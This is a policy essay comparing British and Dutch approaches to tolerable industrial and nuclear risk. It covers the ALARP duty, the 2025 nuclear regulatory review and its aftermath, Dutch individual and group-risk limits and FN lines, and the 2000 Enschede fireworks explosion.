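The European Commission thought the British duty protected workers too little. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work". Member states could relax this requirement for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. The Commission argued that "reasonably practicable" added an excuse the directive did not allow, because an employer could escape liability by showing that a precaution was too expensive. It took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in case C-127/05.

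Britain replied that the excuse was very narrow. Employers faced prosecution unless they could prove they had done all that was reasonably practicable, and a court would accept cost as a reason for not doing more only if it was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

In June 2007 the Court dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The judgment left the 1974 Act intact, but the Court did not rule that weighing lives against money was right or that any particular factor was high enough. Britain's defence had also relied on the strictness of the gross disproportion test, which Lord Mance questioned four years later and the 2025 review proposed to abandon.

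### The evidence of wasted spending

Fingleton, an economist, called the British nuclear sector's safety record excellent and said he did not intend to weaken safety. He complained that companies and regulators spent heavily on risk reductions too small to matter.

Two of Fingleton's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established design that Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. In the first, some inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifts at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable delay and expense. In the second, the designers added fine filters to two ventilation systems, a change he calls expensive. The filters reduced emissions by an amount equal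 to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

The filters' value can be roughly estimated using the standard risk figure, a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. One ten-thousandth of the public limit is 0.0001 millisieverts, which carries a 1 in 200 million chance of death. Even if 10,000 neighbours each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, the filters would avert 0.003 deaths. At HSE's 2001 valuation, that reduction is worth £3,000, or £30,000 when multiplied by a factor of 10.

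If the filters cost much more than that, they look like a waste of money. But the test in Edwards would already have excused the company from buying them, so the test is not at fault. Fingleton's findings suggest that the problem is how companies apply it. He found that most argued about reasonable practicability in words and seldom calculated the cost, and that many thought an extra safety feature would be less trouble than an argument with the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue over earthquake protection for a new building, and it saved about £94 million and nine months under the existing law.

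Safety specialists have made similar complaints. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that regulators sometimes tell operators that only a court can settle what the law requires, and that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. Only the operator faces the consequences of being wrong, so it has little reason to challenge them. This is a better argument for clarifying the law than the filters are, since a company that cannot predict how a court would rule may sensibly spend more on safety than it needs to. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* attributes the excess to fear of what a nuclear failure would do, which pushes ALARP "to its limit". A new definition would do little to reduce that fear.

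Critics doubted whether the waste was as widespread as the review implied. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) objected that the interim report portrayed regulators as slow, cumbersome and unconcerned about wasting resources, which was "not a picture we recognise" from the campaign's dealings with them. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, complained that the review made claims about excessive caution without evidence that readers could easily check. Fingleton left out direct references to the evidence for his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. That may have been the only way to get companies to criticise their own regulator, but it also means that outsiders cannot look up what the filters cost or learn why the inspectors questioned the fuel pool.

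Prospect, the union that represents professional staff at nuclear companies and their regulators, took a different view in *Time to stop talking and start acting*. It agreed with the review that ministers were pressing regulators to support growth without letting them pay enough to keep good people. Fingleton also blamed some of the excess on companies that lacked the expertise to defend a cheaper design. If staffing is the problem, a looser legal test may save less than he hoped, because someone still has to be confident enough to apply it.

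### A dose a hundred times below nature's

ONR's "basic safety objective" for people living near a nuclear site is a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. This is HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year divided by a risk of 5% per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from nature and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. Fingleton concluded in the review that the objective was far stricter than anything people would recognise as broadly acceptable.

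The comparison with nature has the same flaw as HSE's comparisons with lightning and road accidents. People in Cornwall receive 8.3 millisieverts a year from radon in the ground, but this does not oblige them to accept more from a power station. The comparison does show how little anyone would gain from reducing a dose that is already at 0.02 millisieverts a year. HSE had given almost the same reason for having a lower level at all.

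Defenders of the objective replied that it was only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. Fingleton answered that ONR had also described its objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies designed plants to meet them. The regulator had tightened its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. HSE had set its benchmark for new stations in a similar way. This approach risks making each improvement the minimum standard for the next plant, even where a further reduction would help nobody.

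### Whether the government should define tolerable risk

In Recommendation 6, Fingleton proposed that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as already reduced far enough, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. At present the legal duty to reduce risk applies even to broadly acceptable risks, though inspectors do not press for further reductions.

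Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure was proportionate. A court would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it might harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. It would also consider official policy guidance and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". Fingleton argued that other countries did not use gross disproportion and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection referred only to proportionate decisions.

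The list of factors would give judges more to consider without specifying how much weight each should carry. It would also remove the rule that a company must pay more for safety than the benefit is strictly worth. At the invented plant, a court might well decide that £500,000 was out of proportion to a benefit of £160,000. The neighbour would then go without the valves, and her risk would remain fifteen times the broadly acceptable level. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) points out that the change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry, since the Act covers every employer.

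The argument for letting the government define tolerability is stronger. A large new reactor could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, according to Fingleton, but the regulator cannot count this when it decides whether to require another safety system. HSE itself wrote in 2001 that it would be proper for the government, rather than HSE, to consider such wider matters. If a risk is tolerable only because of some benefit, somebody has to judge that benefit, and ministers have a better claim to do so than inspectors. Fingleton added that ministers had never given clear guidance, which left regulators to fill the gap.

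Stirling and Johnstone also criticised the review for taking the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and not comparing it with other ways of generating low-carbon electricity. If people accept options rather than risks, as Fischhoff and his colleagues argued, a government that asks them to tolerate more risk to avoid burning gas should at least consider whether wind or solar power would do so with less risk.

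The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers were more concerned that the reforms put regulators' independence at risk. Parliament keeps regulators such as ONR at arm's length from ministers so that politics and economics do not drive decisions about safety. The barristers also warned that if officials describe caution as inefficiency, they change the starting point for judging what is proportionate. HSE had left elected politicians to judge the benefits, so the public could at least see who was responsible for each judgement.

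### A panel instead of ministers

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to the review, supported all 47 recommendations but did not adopt all of this. Ministers promised that an independent panel of experts, rather than ministers themselves, would define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026. HSE's framework, the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation risk would stay the same. Regulators would "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's advice, and the government would act further only if this did not achieve what it wanted.

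It also kept gross disproportion, which ministers planned to define in law, for nuclear employers only, after a consultation by the summer. Shanks (2026) assured Parliament in *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that this would not reduce protection for workers or the public. A clear definition could help companies that now overspend because they are unsure what the term requires. But if Parliament sets a lower factor for nuclear sites than courts apply elsewhere, people living beside a reactor will have a weaker claim to further safety improvements than people living beside a chemical works, despite HSE's aim of treating hazards consistently.

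The response did blur the old division of labour in one respect, because the government promised to give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security. With that objective, ONR will have to weigh some of the benefits itself. A resident who loses an argument about a safety system may then find it hard to tell whether ONR decided as it did because the risk was small or because the electricity was urgently needed.

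Outside the nuclear sector, HSE plans to keep its current principles. In June 2025, five months before Fingleton reported, it said that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving its tolerability framework onto web pages, but that it had "no intent to change the principles".

### New numbers before the panel reported

The regulators mostly welcomed reform. ONR helped the government and industry write nine principles for applying ALARP and its environmental counterpart, and endorsed them in February 2026, according to its *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that regulators urgently needed to provide more certainty. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that in September he promised to be more agile in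 enabling nuclear projects and "unwavering on safety".

The tolerability panel missed its deadline, and ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings on 27 July. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that the definitions of risk were over 90 days late. The think tank found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. By then, a different panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, had begun meeting to oversee the reforms as a whole (ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026)).

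ONR has already proposed renaming the basic safety objectives "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that inspectors use them to decide where to direct their attention and that they are not targets for companies. Its July consultation also proposed raising the level for people living near a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR said that it had considered actual doses around nuclear sites, how accurately those doses can be measured, and the performance of existing and modern designs.

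These are sensible practical reasons, and the new level is still a tenth of the legal limit. But it no longer matches the risk ONR used to derive the old one. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts a year carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of death, five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. ONR's draft principles still give 1 in a million as the top of the broadly acceptable band and define the regulatory focus level as that boundary. Since the government has kept the standard model of radiation risk, ONR cannot justify the difference by arguing that small doses are harmless. It could defend 1 in 200,000 as a reasonable point for inspectors to stop, but it would need a reason other than HSE's comparison with the risk of electrocution at home.

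Anyone could respond to the consultation, which closed on 18 September. It included questions on whether the new values achieved "more proportionate regulation at very low doses" and whether the revised framework suited innovative designs. None of the questions was about what level of risk people living near a nuclear site would tolerate.

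## The Dutch individual and group risk numbers

The Dutch limit for someone living near a hazardous plant is a 1 in a million chance of death a year, a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for the British public. The government set it out in 1989 in *Premises for Risk Management*, a policy document that accompanied its first National Environmental Policy Plan. The document also contained a criterion line for group risk, the Dutch version of societal risk. That line is much stricter about large accidents than the British one. Officials had developed these numbers over the previous decade, drawing on flood protection, regional studies of the chemical industry and a long argument about liquefied petroleum gas (LPG).

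### From dikes to filling stations

Until the 1930s, Dutch engineers usually built a dike slightly higher than the last flood. Two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, instead used tidal records to estimate how often the sea would rise above a given level. Their work led to a warning in 1939 that the dikes in the south-west were inadequate, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, but the government did not act on it. In 1953 a storm flooded the region and killed more than 1,800 people. The Delta Committee then proposed dikes so high that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years, and its recommendation became law. This gave parliament some experience of debating safety as a probability. Ben Ale, who took part in making Dutch risk policy from its early stages, writes in *Risk is of all Time* (2005) that this experience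 "came in handy" when parliament turned to industry.

Industrial accidents became a political problem in the mid-1970s. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and the Dutch company that owned part of the plant insisted that this could not happen in the Netherlands. The next year, an explosion at its own works in Beek killed 14 people. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) describes how the Rijnmond Authority, the regional government around Rotterdam's port, then commissioned a study of six installations, modelled on the Canvey Island study. It showed that engineers could calculate the risks, though slowly and at great expense. The participating chemical companies refused to help develop the method further because they did not want to build weapons for the "enemy". The northern province of Groningen drew up its own criteria for dangerous substances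 in the late 1970s, including an FN line with a slope of −2.

LPG forced the national government to decide what level of risk it would accept. Oil-exporting countries used to burn off the gas, but after the 1973 oil crisis they charged for it, so oil companies looked for customers and sold it as motor fuel. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at a filling station in Wijchen, without hurting anyone. Without waiting for legislation, the chief inspector for the environment told his inspectors to refuse a permit to any LPG station with too many people nearby. He allowed no buildings within 25 metres of the tank, at most two houses or ten office workers between 25 and 50 metres, and at most 15 houses or 60 office workers between 100 and 150 metres. He set no restriction beyond 150 metres.

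In 1980 a government committee began work on a policy for the whole LPG trade. If it chose between the alternatives on safety alone, and one alternative was not to use LPG, it would always have to choose that one. Ale explains that the committee could avoid this conclusion only by establishing that some remaining risk was acceptable. Its chairman, Gruijters, asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere, and the committee decided that it could, provided the stopping point came from a general policy and not from the LPG trade itself. The case of an American company in Bergen op Zoom had already shown that the idea could work. The company could stay in business only if the authorities accepted some risk, and they reached an arrangement with it based on a quantified risk assessment.

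This is a good argument for having a limit, since without one either every hazardous activity must stop or each decision must start from scratch. But the argument does not help to choose the limit. The government put figures for both individual and group risk into a memorandum on LPG that reached parliament in February 1984. About 800 filling stations exceeded these figures, and the government paid to move, modify or close only 204 before the money ran out.

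### Several routes to one in a million

The usual account of the individual limit begins with the people least likely to die of anything. For children in their early teens, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 10,000. The government decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to this, which gives

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year.

Starting from the safest age group has a clear advantage over HSE's starting point, the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Children cannot choose where they live, and a limit that is small compared with their existing risk of death is small compared with everyone else's. A child with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year would face double that chance if exposed to the maximum risk HSE allows. But the 1% is a judgement, as HSE's division by ten was, and 2% or 0.5% would have fitted the argument equally well.

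Ale traces the same number to the dikes instead. If the sea reaches the top of a dike once in 10,000 years, the dike collapses in one of ten such cases, and a given resident drowns in one of ten collapses, the yearly risk of drowning is 1 in a million. He adds that this was also about 1% of the risk of dying on the roads in the mid-1980s. Buschmann, a consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, had used the same dike standard in 1972 but assumed that a flood would kill one resident in 1,000, which gave a risk of 1 in 10 million. He called this negligible. In 1975 Van Trier told a safety congress in Amsterdam that 1 in a million was the accepted figure for voluntary risks, and that the figure for involuntary risks should be a thousand times lower.

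| Starting point | Calculation | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Safest age group | 1 in 10,000 × 1% | 1 in a million |
| Road deaths, mid-1980s | about 1 in 10,000 × 1% | about 1 in a million |
| Dikes, according to Ale | 1 in 10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 in a million |
| Dikes, according to Buschmann | 1 in 10,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Voluntary risks, according to Van Trier | 1 in a million ÷ 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

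Three of the five calculations agree, but they do not confirm one another as separate measurements would, because each starts near 1 in 10,000 and then divides by a hundred. The dike calculation looks the most like a precedent, because parliament adopted that standard. However, according to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, the flood standards came largely from weighing the cost of dikes against the damage they would prevent, and did not consider loss of life separately. Parliament had chosen the height of a dike, and others later calculated a resident's resulting chance of drowning. Buschmann's and Ale's estimates differed by a factor of ten.

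### How the group-risk line got its slope

Ale reports that officials derived the starting point of the group-risk line from the inspector's rules for LPG stations and the individual limit. That point was a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing ten or more people. He does not show the calculation. The LPG rules were an emergency measure on how many houses could stand near a tank, and they contained no probabilities.

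Officials then had to choose a slope. The technical literature of the time offered values from −1.2 to −2, and they took the steepest. With a slope of −2 the line has the form F = C/N². Putting in the starting point gives

0.00001 = C/10², so C = 0.001 and F = 0.001/N² for ten or more deaths.

Ale attributes the slope to an apparent aversion to large disasters. He writes only that "it was decided", without saying by whom. The ministry responsible for the environment led the work, and ministers answered to parliament for the result. The slope was therefore an official decision about how the public felt. The Health Council of the Netherlands, an independent body that advises the government on science, later concluded in *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) that the slope was "not justified on empirical grounds", which left it unclear how far the line reflected people's perceptions.

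With a slope of −2, one accident that kills 100 people in effect counts as much as a hundred accidents that kill ten each, even though the smaller accidents would kill 1,000 people in total.

Jonkman and colleagues point out that the government first made the line for LPG filling stations and later applied it to all sites covered by the Seveso directive, the European law on major industrial hazards. A filling station and a refinery must therefore meet the same line, though they differ greatly in size and in what it costs to make them safer. For transport, a policy paper published by the Tweede Kamer (1996), the lower house of parliament, set the value for ten or more deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year for each kilometre of route, which is ten times looser than the line for a plant. A 50-kilometre railway at this level throughout would have an accident killing ten or more people about once in 200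 years.

### The invented plant under both countries' criteria

HSE's criterion is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending it with a slope of −1 gives the line F = 0.01/N. The table applies this line and the Dutch one to the plant from the first section.

| Deaths (N) | The plant's frequency of N or more deaths | Allowed by the British line | Allowed by the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
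| 20 | 0.00011 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000000025 |

The plant's risk is well below the British line, but it exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 44 at 20 deaths and 400 at 200 deaths. The Dutch line is stricter than the British one by a factor of ten times the number of deaths, so at 200 deaths it is 2,000 times stricter.

The plant fails the Dutch limit because of both the line's steep slope and its starting point, and the starting point matters more at 20 deaths. A line through the same starting point with a slope of −1, which gives no extra weight to disasters, would be F = 0.0001/N. The plant would still fail by a factor of 22 at 20 deaths and 20 at 200, so a Dutch official using that line would still have to refuse it. The steeper Dutch slope doubles the failure at 20 deaths and makes it 20 times worse at 200.

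Dutch individual risk is calculated for a place, assuming that an average, unprotected person is always there. At the house of the woman by the fence, that risk is 15 in a million a year, which is 15 times the Dutch limit. In Britain, she is in the tolerable band.

These failures are large, but the estimates also contain large errors. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that when several research teams have assessed the same installation, their results have differed by orders of magnitude. A second team might find that the plant only just exceeded the Dutch line at 20 deaths, or that it failed the British one.

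The practical difference between the two countries is also smaller than the gap between their limits. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found it surprising that Britain and the Netherlands have very similar land use and levels of risk, given how much their laws and history differ. One reason may be that HSE's planning advice is much stricter than its limit. HSE raises no safety objection to new housing where the risk is below 1 in a million, which is exactly the Dutch limit. British operators also have to keep reducing risk below the British limit. Comparing only 1 in 10,000 with 1 in a million is misleading because the first is the most risk British regulators will tolerate, while Dutch planners use the second to draw a boundary on a map.

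### What parliament received

The government gave parliament a first version of *Premises for Risk Management* in 1985 and the full version in 1989. According to Ale, the government wanted its departments to measure risk in the same way, wanted the policy to reflect the greater weight people gave to the size of a disaster, and hoped to end long disputes between neighbours and companies over every permit. Officials expected that if parliament agreed on one approach, they would no longer have to defend the level of risk for each permit.

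The third aim shows how differently the two countries justified their limits. In Britain, objectors could question HSE about its figures at a public inquiry into a particular reactor. Dutch ministers wanted to settle the figures nationally to make such arguments unnecessary. They had a better claim than HSE to decide for the country, because they were answerable to parliament and put the numbers before it. But people who objected to a new chemical plant in the 1990s would find that the main question had been settled years earlier in an appendix to an environmental plan.

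The government also asked parliament to support the limits before anyone could tell how many sites would fail them or what it would cost to fix those sites. Few people had calculated the risks of hazardous activities outside the chemical industry. The government therefore published the limits as policy and postponed binding regulations until it knew more. This was prudent, and it let members of parliament endorse strict limits without yet having to tell anyone to move.

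The 1989 policy also set a lower level, at 1% of each limit, below which risk counted as negligible. This level was 1 in 100 million a year for individual risk and F = 0.00001/N² for group risk. Between this level and the limit, companies had to make risk "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty much like the British ALARP.

In October 1993 the environment minister wrote to the lower house about how to deal with the negligible level, and members discussed the government's approach to risk that December. The government then dropped the level from its policy on industrial accidents and relied on ALARA alone below the limit. Such a level is hard to reconcile with a duty to do whatever is reasonable, because it excuses a company from making a cheap improvement once its estimated risk is low enough. It can also become a target. In other parts of Dutch environmental policy the lower figure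 was called a "target value", and the Health Council of the Netherlands found that successive documents used the term both for a permanently sustainable level and for a goal to reach within 10 or 20 years. British nuclear regulators later had similar trouble with companies that designed plants to meet the level at which inspectors stop asking questions.

The Dutch negligible level was also too low to be much use. HSE's broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million. A Dutch company at that level only just met the Dutch limit, and had to reduce its risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 million, before the risk counted as negligible. Nobody could use accident records to check whether it had done so.

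### Whether people mind large accidents more

The Dutch slope depends on a claim about public values. Researchers can test such claims by asking people, as economists and psychologists in Britain did for transport, where governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing different kinds of death.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked members of the public to compare preventing a single large accident on the London Underground with preventing the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Respondents as a whole gave no extra weight to the large accident. When asked to compare deaths on the Underground with deaths on the roads, they valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more highly, for reasons such as passengers' lack of control over the danger.

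Both economists later joined a larger team that included Nick Pidgeon, whose chapter had caused the quarrel at the Royal Society. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety*, asked people to weigh deaths prevented on the roads against deaths prevented on the railways, in house fires and in fires in public places. People perceived these hazards very differently but put similar values on preventing a death from each. In *Responsibility, Scale and the Valuation of Rail Safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found no support for spending more per life to prevent large train crashes. People cared much more about whether the victims had brought the accident on themselves.

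These results count against a slope of −2, which implies that each death in a 100-death accident matters ten times as much as a death in a ten-death accident. The 50% premium for the Underground is much smaller and has no connection to the scale of accidents. But the respondents were British, and they were asked about trains and roads, not about industrial accidents such as a gas cloud drifting over a town. Dutch research on industrial hazards gives some support to the view that large accidents deserve extra weight. The psychologist Charles Vlek concluded in 1990 that people's acceptance of a risky activity depended mainly on its benefits, on how controllable it seemed and on how bad the worst credible accident would be.

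Both findings could be true. A resident may be most afraid of the plant that could kill hundreds and still think, when asked how to spend a safety budget, that every life counts equally. In that case a regulator cannot set the line just by following public values, because it has to choose between what people fear and what they would decide on reflection.

The Dutch government has not applied the same aversion to floods. *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan's (2008) doctoral thesis comparing the two policies, found that the cost-benefit studies for the dikes gave every death the same weight however many people died together. Flood risk is also far higher. Jonkman and colleagues calculated the value of C at which a line of slope −2 would just allow the flood risk in each part of the country. For the two worst areas it was above 100, more than 100,000 times the 0.001 allowed for an industrial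 plant. The comparison is rough, since one of these areas may hold hundreds of thousands of people, and the sea can't be shut down as a plant can. But if aversion to mass death were a settled Dutch value, it should have had some influence on flood policy, because floods are the country's most likely cause of mass death.

A defender of the slope could replace the claim about feelings with HSE's argument that large accidents cause social disruption, which the Dutch line was partly meant to represent. That is a better argument, because a town that loses 200 people may also lose its school and its doctors. But the Health Council of the Netherlands thought the number of deaths was an inadequate measure of something so complex. An evacuation that empties a city for a month but kills nobody does not appear on an FN curve.

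### Why criterion lines give inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) made a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Societal Risk?*, one that applies whatever slope a regulator chooses. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, so the result depends only on the curve's worst point.

Two more invented plants can be compared with the British line, F = 0.01/N. Plant A's curve lies exactly on the line from 1 death to 1,000. Plant B can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00011 a year.

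The expected number of deaths at each plant is the sum of F over every value of N, because an accident that kills 100 people counts once at N = 1, once at N = 2 and so on up to 100. For plant A this gives

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year.

For plant B it gives 100 × 0.00011 = 0.011 deaths a year. Plant A kills almost seven times as many people on average and can have accidents ten times as large. Plant A passes because it never goes above the line. Plant B fails because the limit at 100 deaths is 0.0001 a year, and B is 10% over.

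Aversion to large accidents does not justify this verdict. Suppose the harm of an accident grows with the square of the number of deaths, so that one killing 100 is a hundred times as bad as one killing ten. Plant A then scores about 20 and plant B scores 1.1, so the plant that passes is 18 times worse. The owner of plant B could also satisfy the regulator, without making anybody safer, by selling half the tanks to a second company. If each half then had a 0.000055 chance per year of its own accident killing 100 people, both would pass.

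Evans and Verlander preferred to add up the expected harm from all possible accidents, with extra weight for large ones if society wants it. This method gives consistent answers, and whoever chooses the weight must state it openly. Its drawback is that a single total doesn't show whether a plant's risk comes from many small accidents or one enormous one, which a fire brigade needs to know.

People who use the lines can reply that a line should prompt an investigation rather than decide its outcome. An inspector can use an FN curve to see at what size of accident a plant looks unusual, and the line to choose which plants to examine first. An inconsistent verdict would then lead to an extra visit to plant B and perhaps a new valve. British practice has mostly worked this way. The advisory committee that drew the first British line used one of its levels to decide which national risks deserved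 a special study, and HSE did not force companies to reduce a purely societal risk. The Dutch treat their line as an orienting value, which an authority may exceed if it explains why.

This is a reasonable defence of visiting plant B, which may not need it, but not of failing to visit plant A, which is much more dangerous. An inspector who also looked at the expected number of deaths would catch plant A, and could calculate that number from the FN curve. The defence also fails wherever a permit depends on the line, because the regulator then refuses the permit instead of discussing the plant's valves with the company.

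### The Health Council's objection to uniform limits

The Health Council set up a committee in 1991 to examine the 1989 policy. Its members included Vlek, as well as a chemical engineer from Shell and a toxicologist from DSM, which owned the plant at Beek. The committee credited the government with bringing environmental risk into the centre of politics with a simple system of limits. It published its criticisms in 1995 and its proposals in 1996.

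The Health Council of the Netherlands mainly criticised the principle that the same harm should have the same limit whatever caused it. It argued that equal numbers did not guarantee equal protection, because scientists calculate the risk of death in different ways for chemicals, radiation and accidents. A rule that nobody may exceed a limit also made it formally impossible to consider the benefits of an activity. The Council thought that a system that considered them would be stricter than the existing limits in some cases and looser in others. It also objected that the policy had no good way of dealing with people exposed to several hazards at once, such as families in old districts with heavy traffic, polluted air and a factory nearby.

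One of the committee's examples was smoking, which is far more likely to kill someone than the benzene that workers inhale, yet the strictest rules apply to benzene. Few people find this absurd, since smokers choose to smoke and enjoy it, but a policy based only on the probability of death cannot explain it. The committee wanted the government to treat like cases alike and to sort risks by how much was uncertain, how far the effects would spread in space and time, and how important the activity was to society. It thought fixed limits would suit routine matters, but that for a large decision such as the expansion of Rotterdam's port, the government should talk with the people involved about the benefits, the risks and who would bear them.

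The proposal comes close to Fischhoff's argument that people accept options, not risks. Both are weak guides for officials because a company with good lawyers can always show that its case is special. The limit of 1 in a million gives a family near a profitable factory the same protection as a family near an unpopular one, and the family near the profitable factory may need it more. If benefits counted, the government could tell a few households that their danger was worth it for everybody else, which was the complaint at Canvey.

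Jongejan argues that an individual limit is about fairness. It stops anyone from bearing too large a share of the danger, which is a good reason to make it the same for everyone. A group-risk line, which does not protect any particular person, is about how much a society should spend to prevent disasters, and the sensible amount depends on what prevention costs. He concludes that people who want one group-risk line for every activity confuse fairness with efficiency. On this view, the government was right to have a uniform individual limit but had little reason to hold refineries to a line it had made for filling stations.

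In later advice to the government, *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing soberly with risks"), De Hollander and Hanemaaijer (2003) went further. They suggested that accepted risks need not be equally large everywhere and could depart from the existing limit, depending on how citizens saw the risk and what it would cost to reduce. The government kept the individual limit. For group risk, it required local authorities to account for their decisions instead of setting a hard legal norm, according to the environment ministry's evaluation of the policy, *Eindrapportage Evaluatie Groepsrisico* (Ministerie van VROM, 2010).

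## Dutch law after the Enschede explosion

On 13 May 2000, a fire at a fireworks depot in the Dutch city of Enschede set off explosions that killed 22 people, including four firefighters, and injured about 950. The depot belonged to SE Fireworks and stood in Roombeek, a neighbourhood of about 3,000 people. The explosions destroyed more than 200 homes and left nearly 300 others uninhabitable, according to the independent inquiry's final report, *De vuurwerkramp* (Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp, 2001). At the time, the Dutch limits on individual and group risk were still only policy. In 2004 the government gave the individual limit the force of law and required local authorities to justify their decisions on group risk in writing.

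### What the permits allowed

The company began in the 1970s as a wholesaler of consumer fireworks, and around 1990 it switched almost entirely to professional display fireworks without applying for a new permit. In 1991 a former employee sent the police a detailed list of breaches. The police passed it to the city, which did nothing. Two years later, city inspectors found that the type and amount of fireworks did not match the permit. They told the company to apply for a new one, which it formally did almost three years later. The Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp called this pattern legalisation, because the company expanded first and the city gave permission afterwards.

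The city published a draft of the new permit in January 1997. The newspaper notice did not mention that the company now stored a different kind of fireworks, or that it wanted to store more. One neighbour wrote to ask how such a business could still be in a residential area. The city's environmental department rejected his objection because it concerned land use, which an environmental permit did not cover, and added that the depot stood on an industrial estate. The inquiry found that the rejection followed the case law, but thought the department should have left out the remark about the estate, because there were homes close by.

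The neighbour also had a good point about land use, because the zoning plan did not allow the storage containers the company was adding. But the city would have checked this only when considering a building permit, and the company never applied for one. The environmental department did not ask the building department whether the company needed one.

The April 1997 permit allowed three containers. In June 1998 a Defence Ministry inspector found seven, and a second permit in July 1999 allowed 14. On the day of the explosion there were 16. The ministry's office for fireworks permits had advised the city to require sprinklers in the room where staff repacked fireworks. The city left this requirement out of the 1999 permit without giving a reason, and the fire started in that room. The city also had not consulted the fire brigade, although four other municipalities that the inquiry examined did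 so routinely.

The depot met the official minimum distances between fireworks and homes. But these distances were based on the assumption that the storage units were far enough apart to stop a fire spreading between them, and by 1999 many were too close together. Most of the fireworks were also much more dangerous than the permits allowed. Dutch importers bought mainly from China, where producers often gave fireworks too low a hazard class, and nobody checked the labels on professional fireworks when they entered the Netherlands. The inquiry concluded that a mass explosion could not have happened if the depot had held only the permitted types.

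This is a serious problem for any numerical limit. An analyst who calculated the depot's risk from its permit and labels would have left out the accident that killed 22 people. The Dutch group-risk line allows one site to have an accident with 22 or more deaths at a frequency of 0.001/22² a year, or about once in 484,000 years. If a thousand depots had each operated exactly at that level for a century, the chance of at least one such accident would have been only about one in five. One explosion is weak evidence of a frequency, but it is much easier to believe that this depot was over the line than that it met the limit and exploded anyway.

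### Who was responsible

The owners argued that they had relied on the city's permits and no inspector had ever forced them to change how they worked. The inquiry replied that a company's trust in the government does not relieve it of its own responsibility. It also strongly criticized the government for learning nothing from a 1991 explosion at a fireworks factory in Culemborg.

The Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp found that officials had handled the permits with almost no involvement from the city's political leaders, let alone its elected council. It wanted councils and parliament to consider in advance which risks they would accept. Parliament had received national limits in 1989, but Enschede's council had never decided that this depot was worth the risk to Roombeek.

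Interior minister de Vries accepted in the cabinet's reply, *Vuurwerkramp Enschede* (2001), that the government had to provide clear rules, good supervision and consistent enforcement. It also had to inform citizens regularly about safety and make clear which authority was responsible for what. The cabinet had already published a draft decree on fireworks. A broader decree on external safety, meaning the safety of people outside a hazardous site, followed in May 2004. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) covers chemical works, LPG stations, certain railway yards and other places that handle dangerous substances. It excludes fireworks depots, which have their own decree, so it would not have applied to SE Fireworks.

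### A limit for homes and a line for groups

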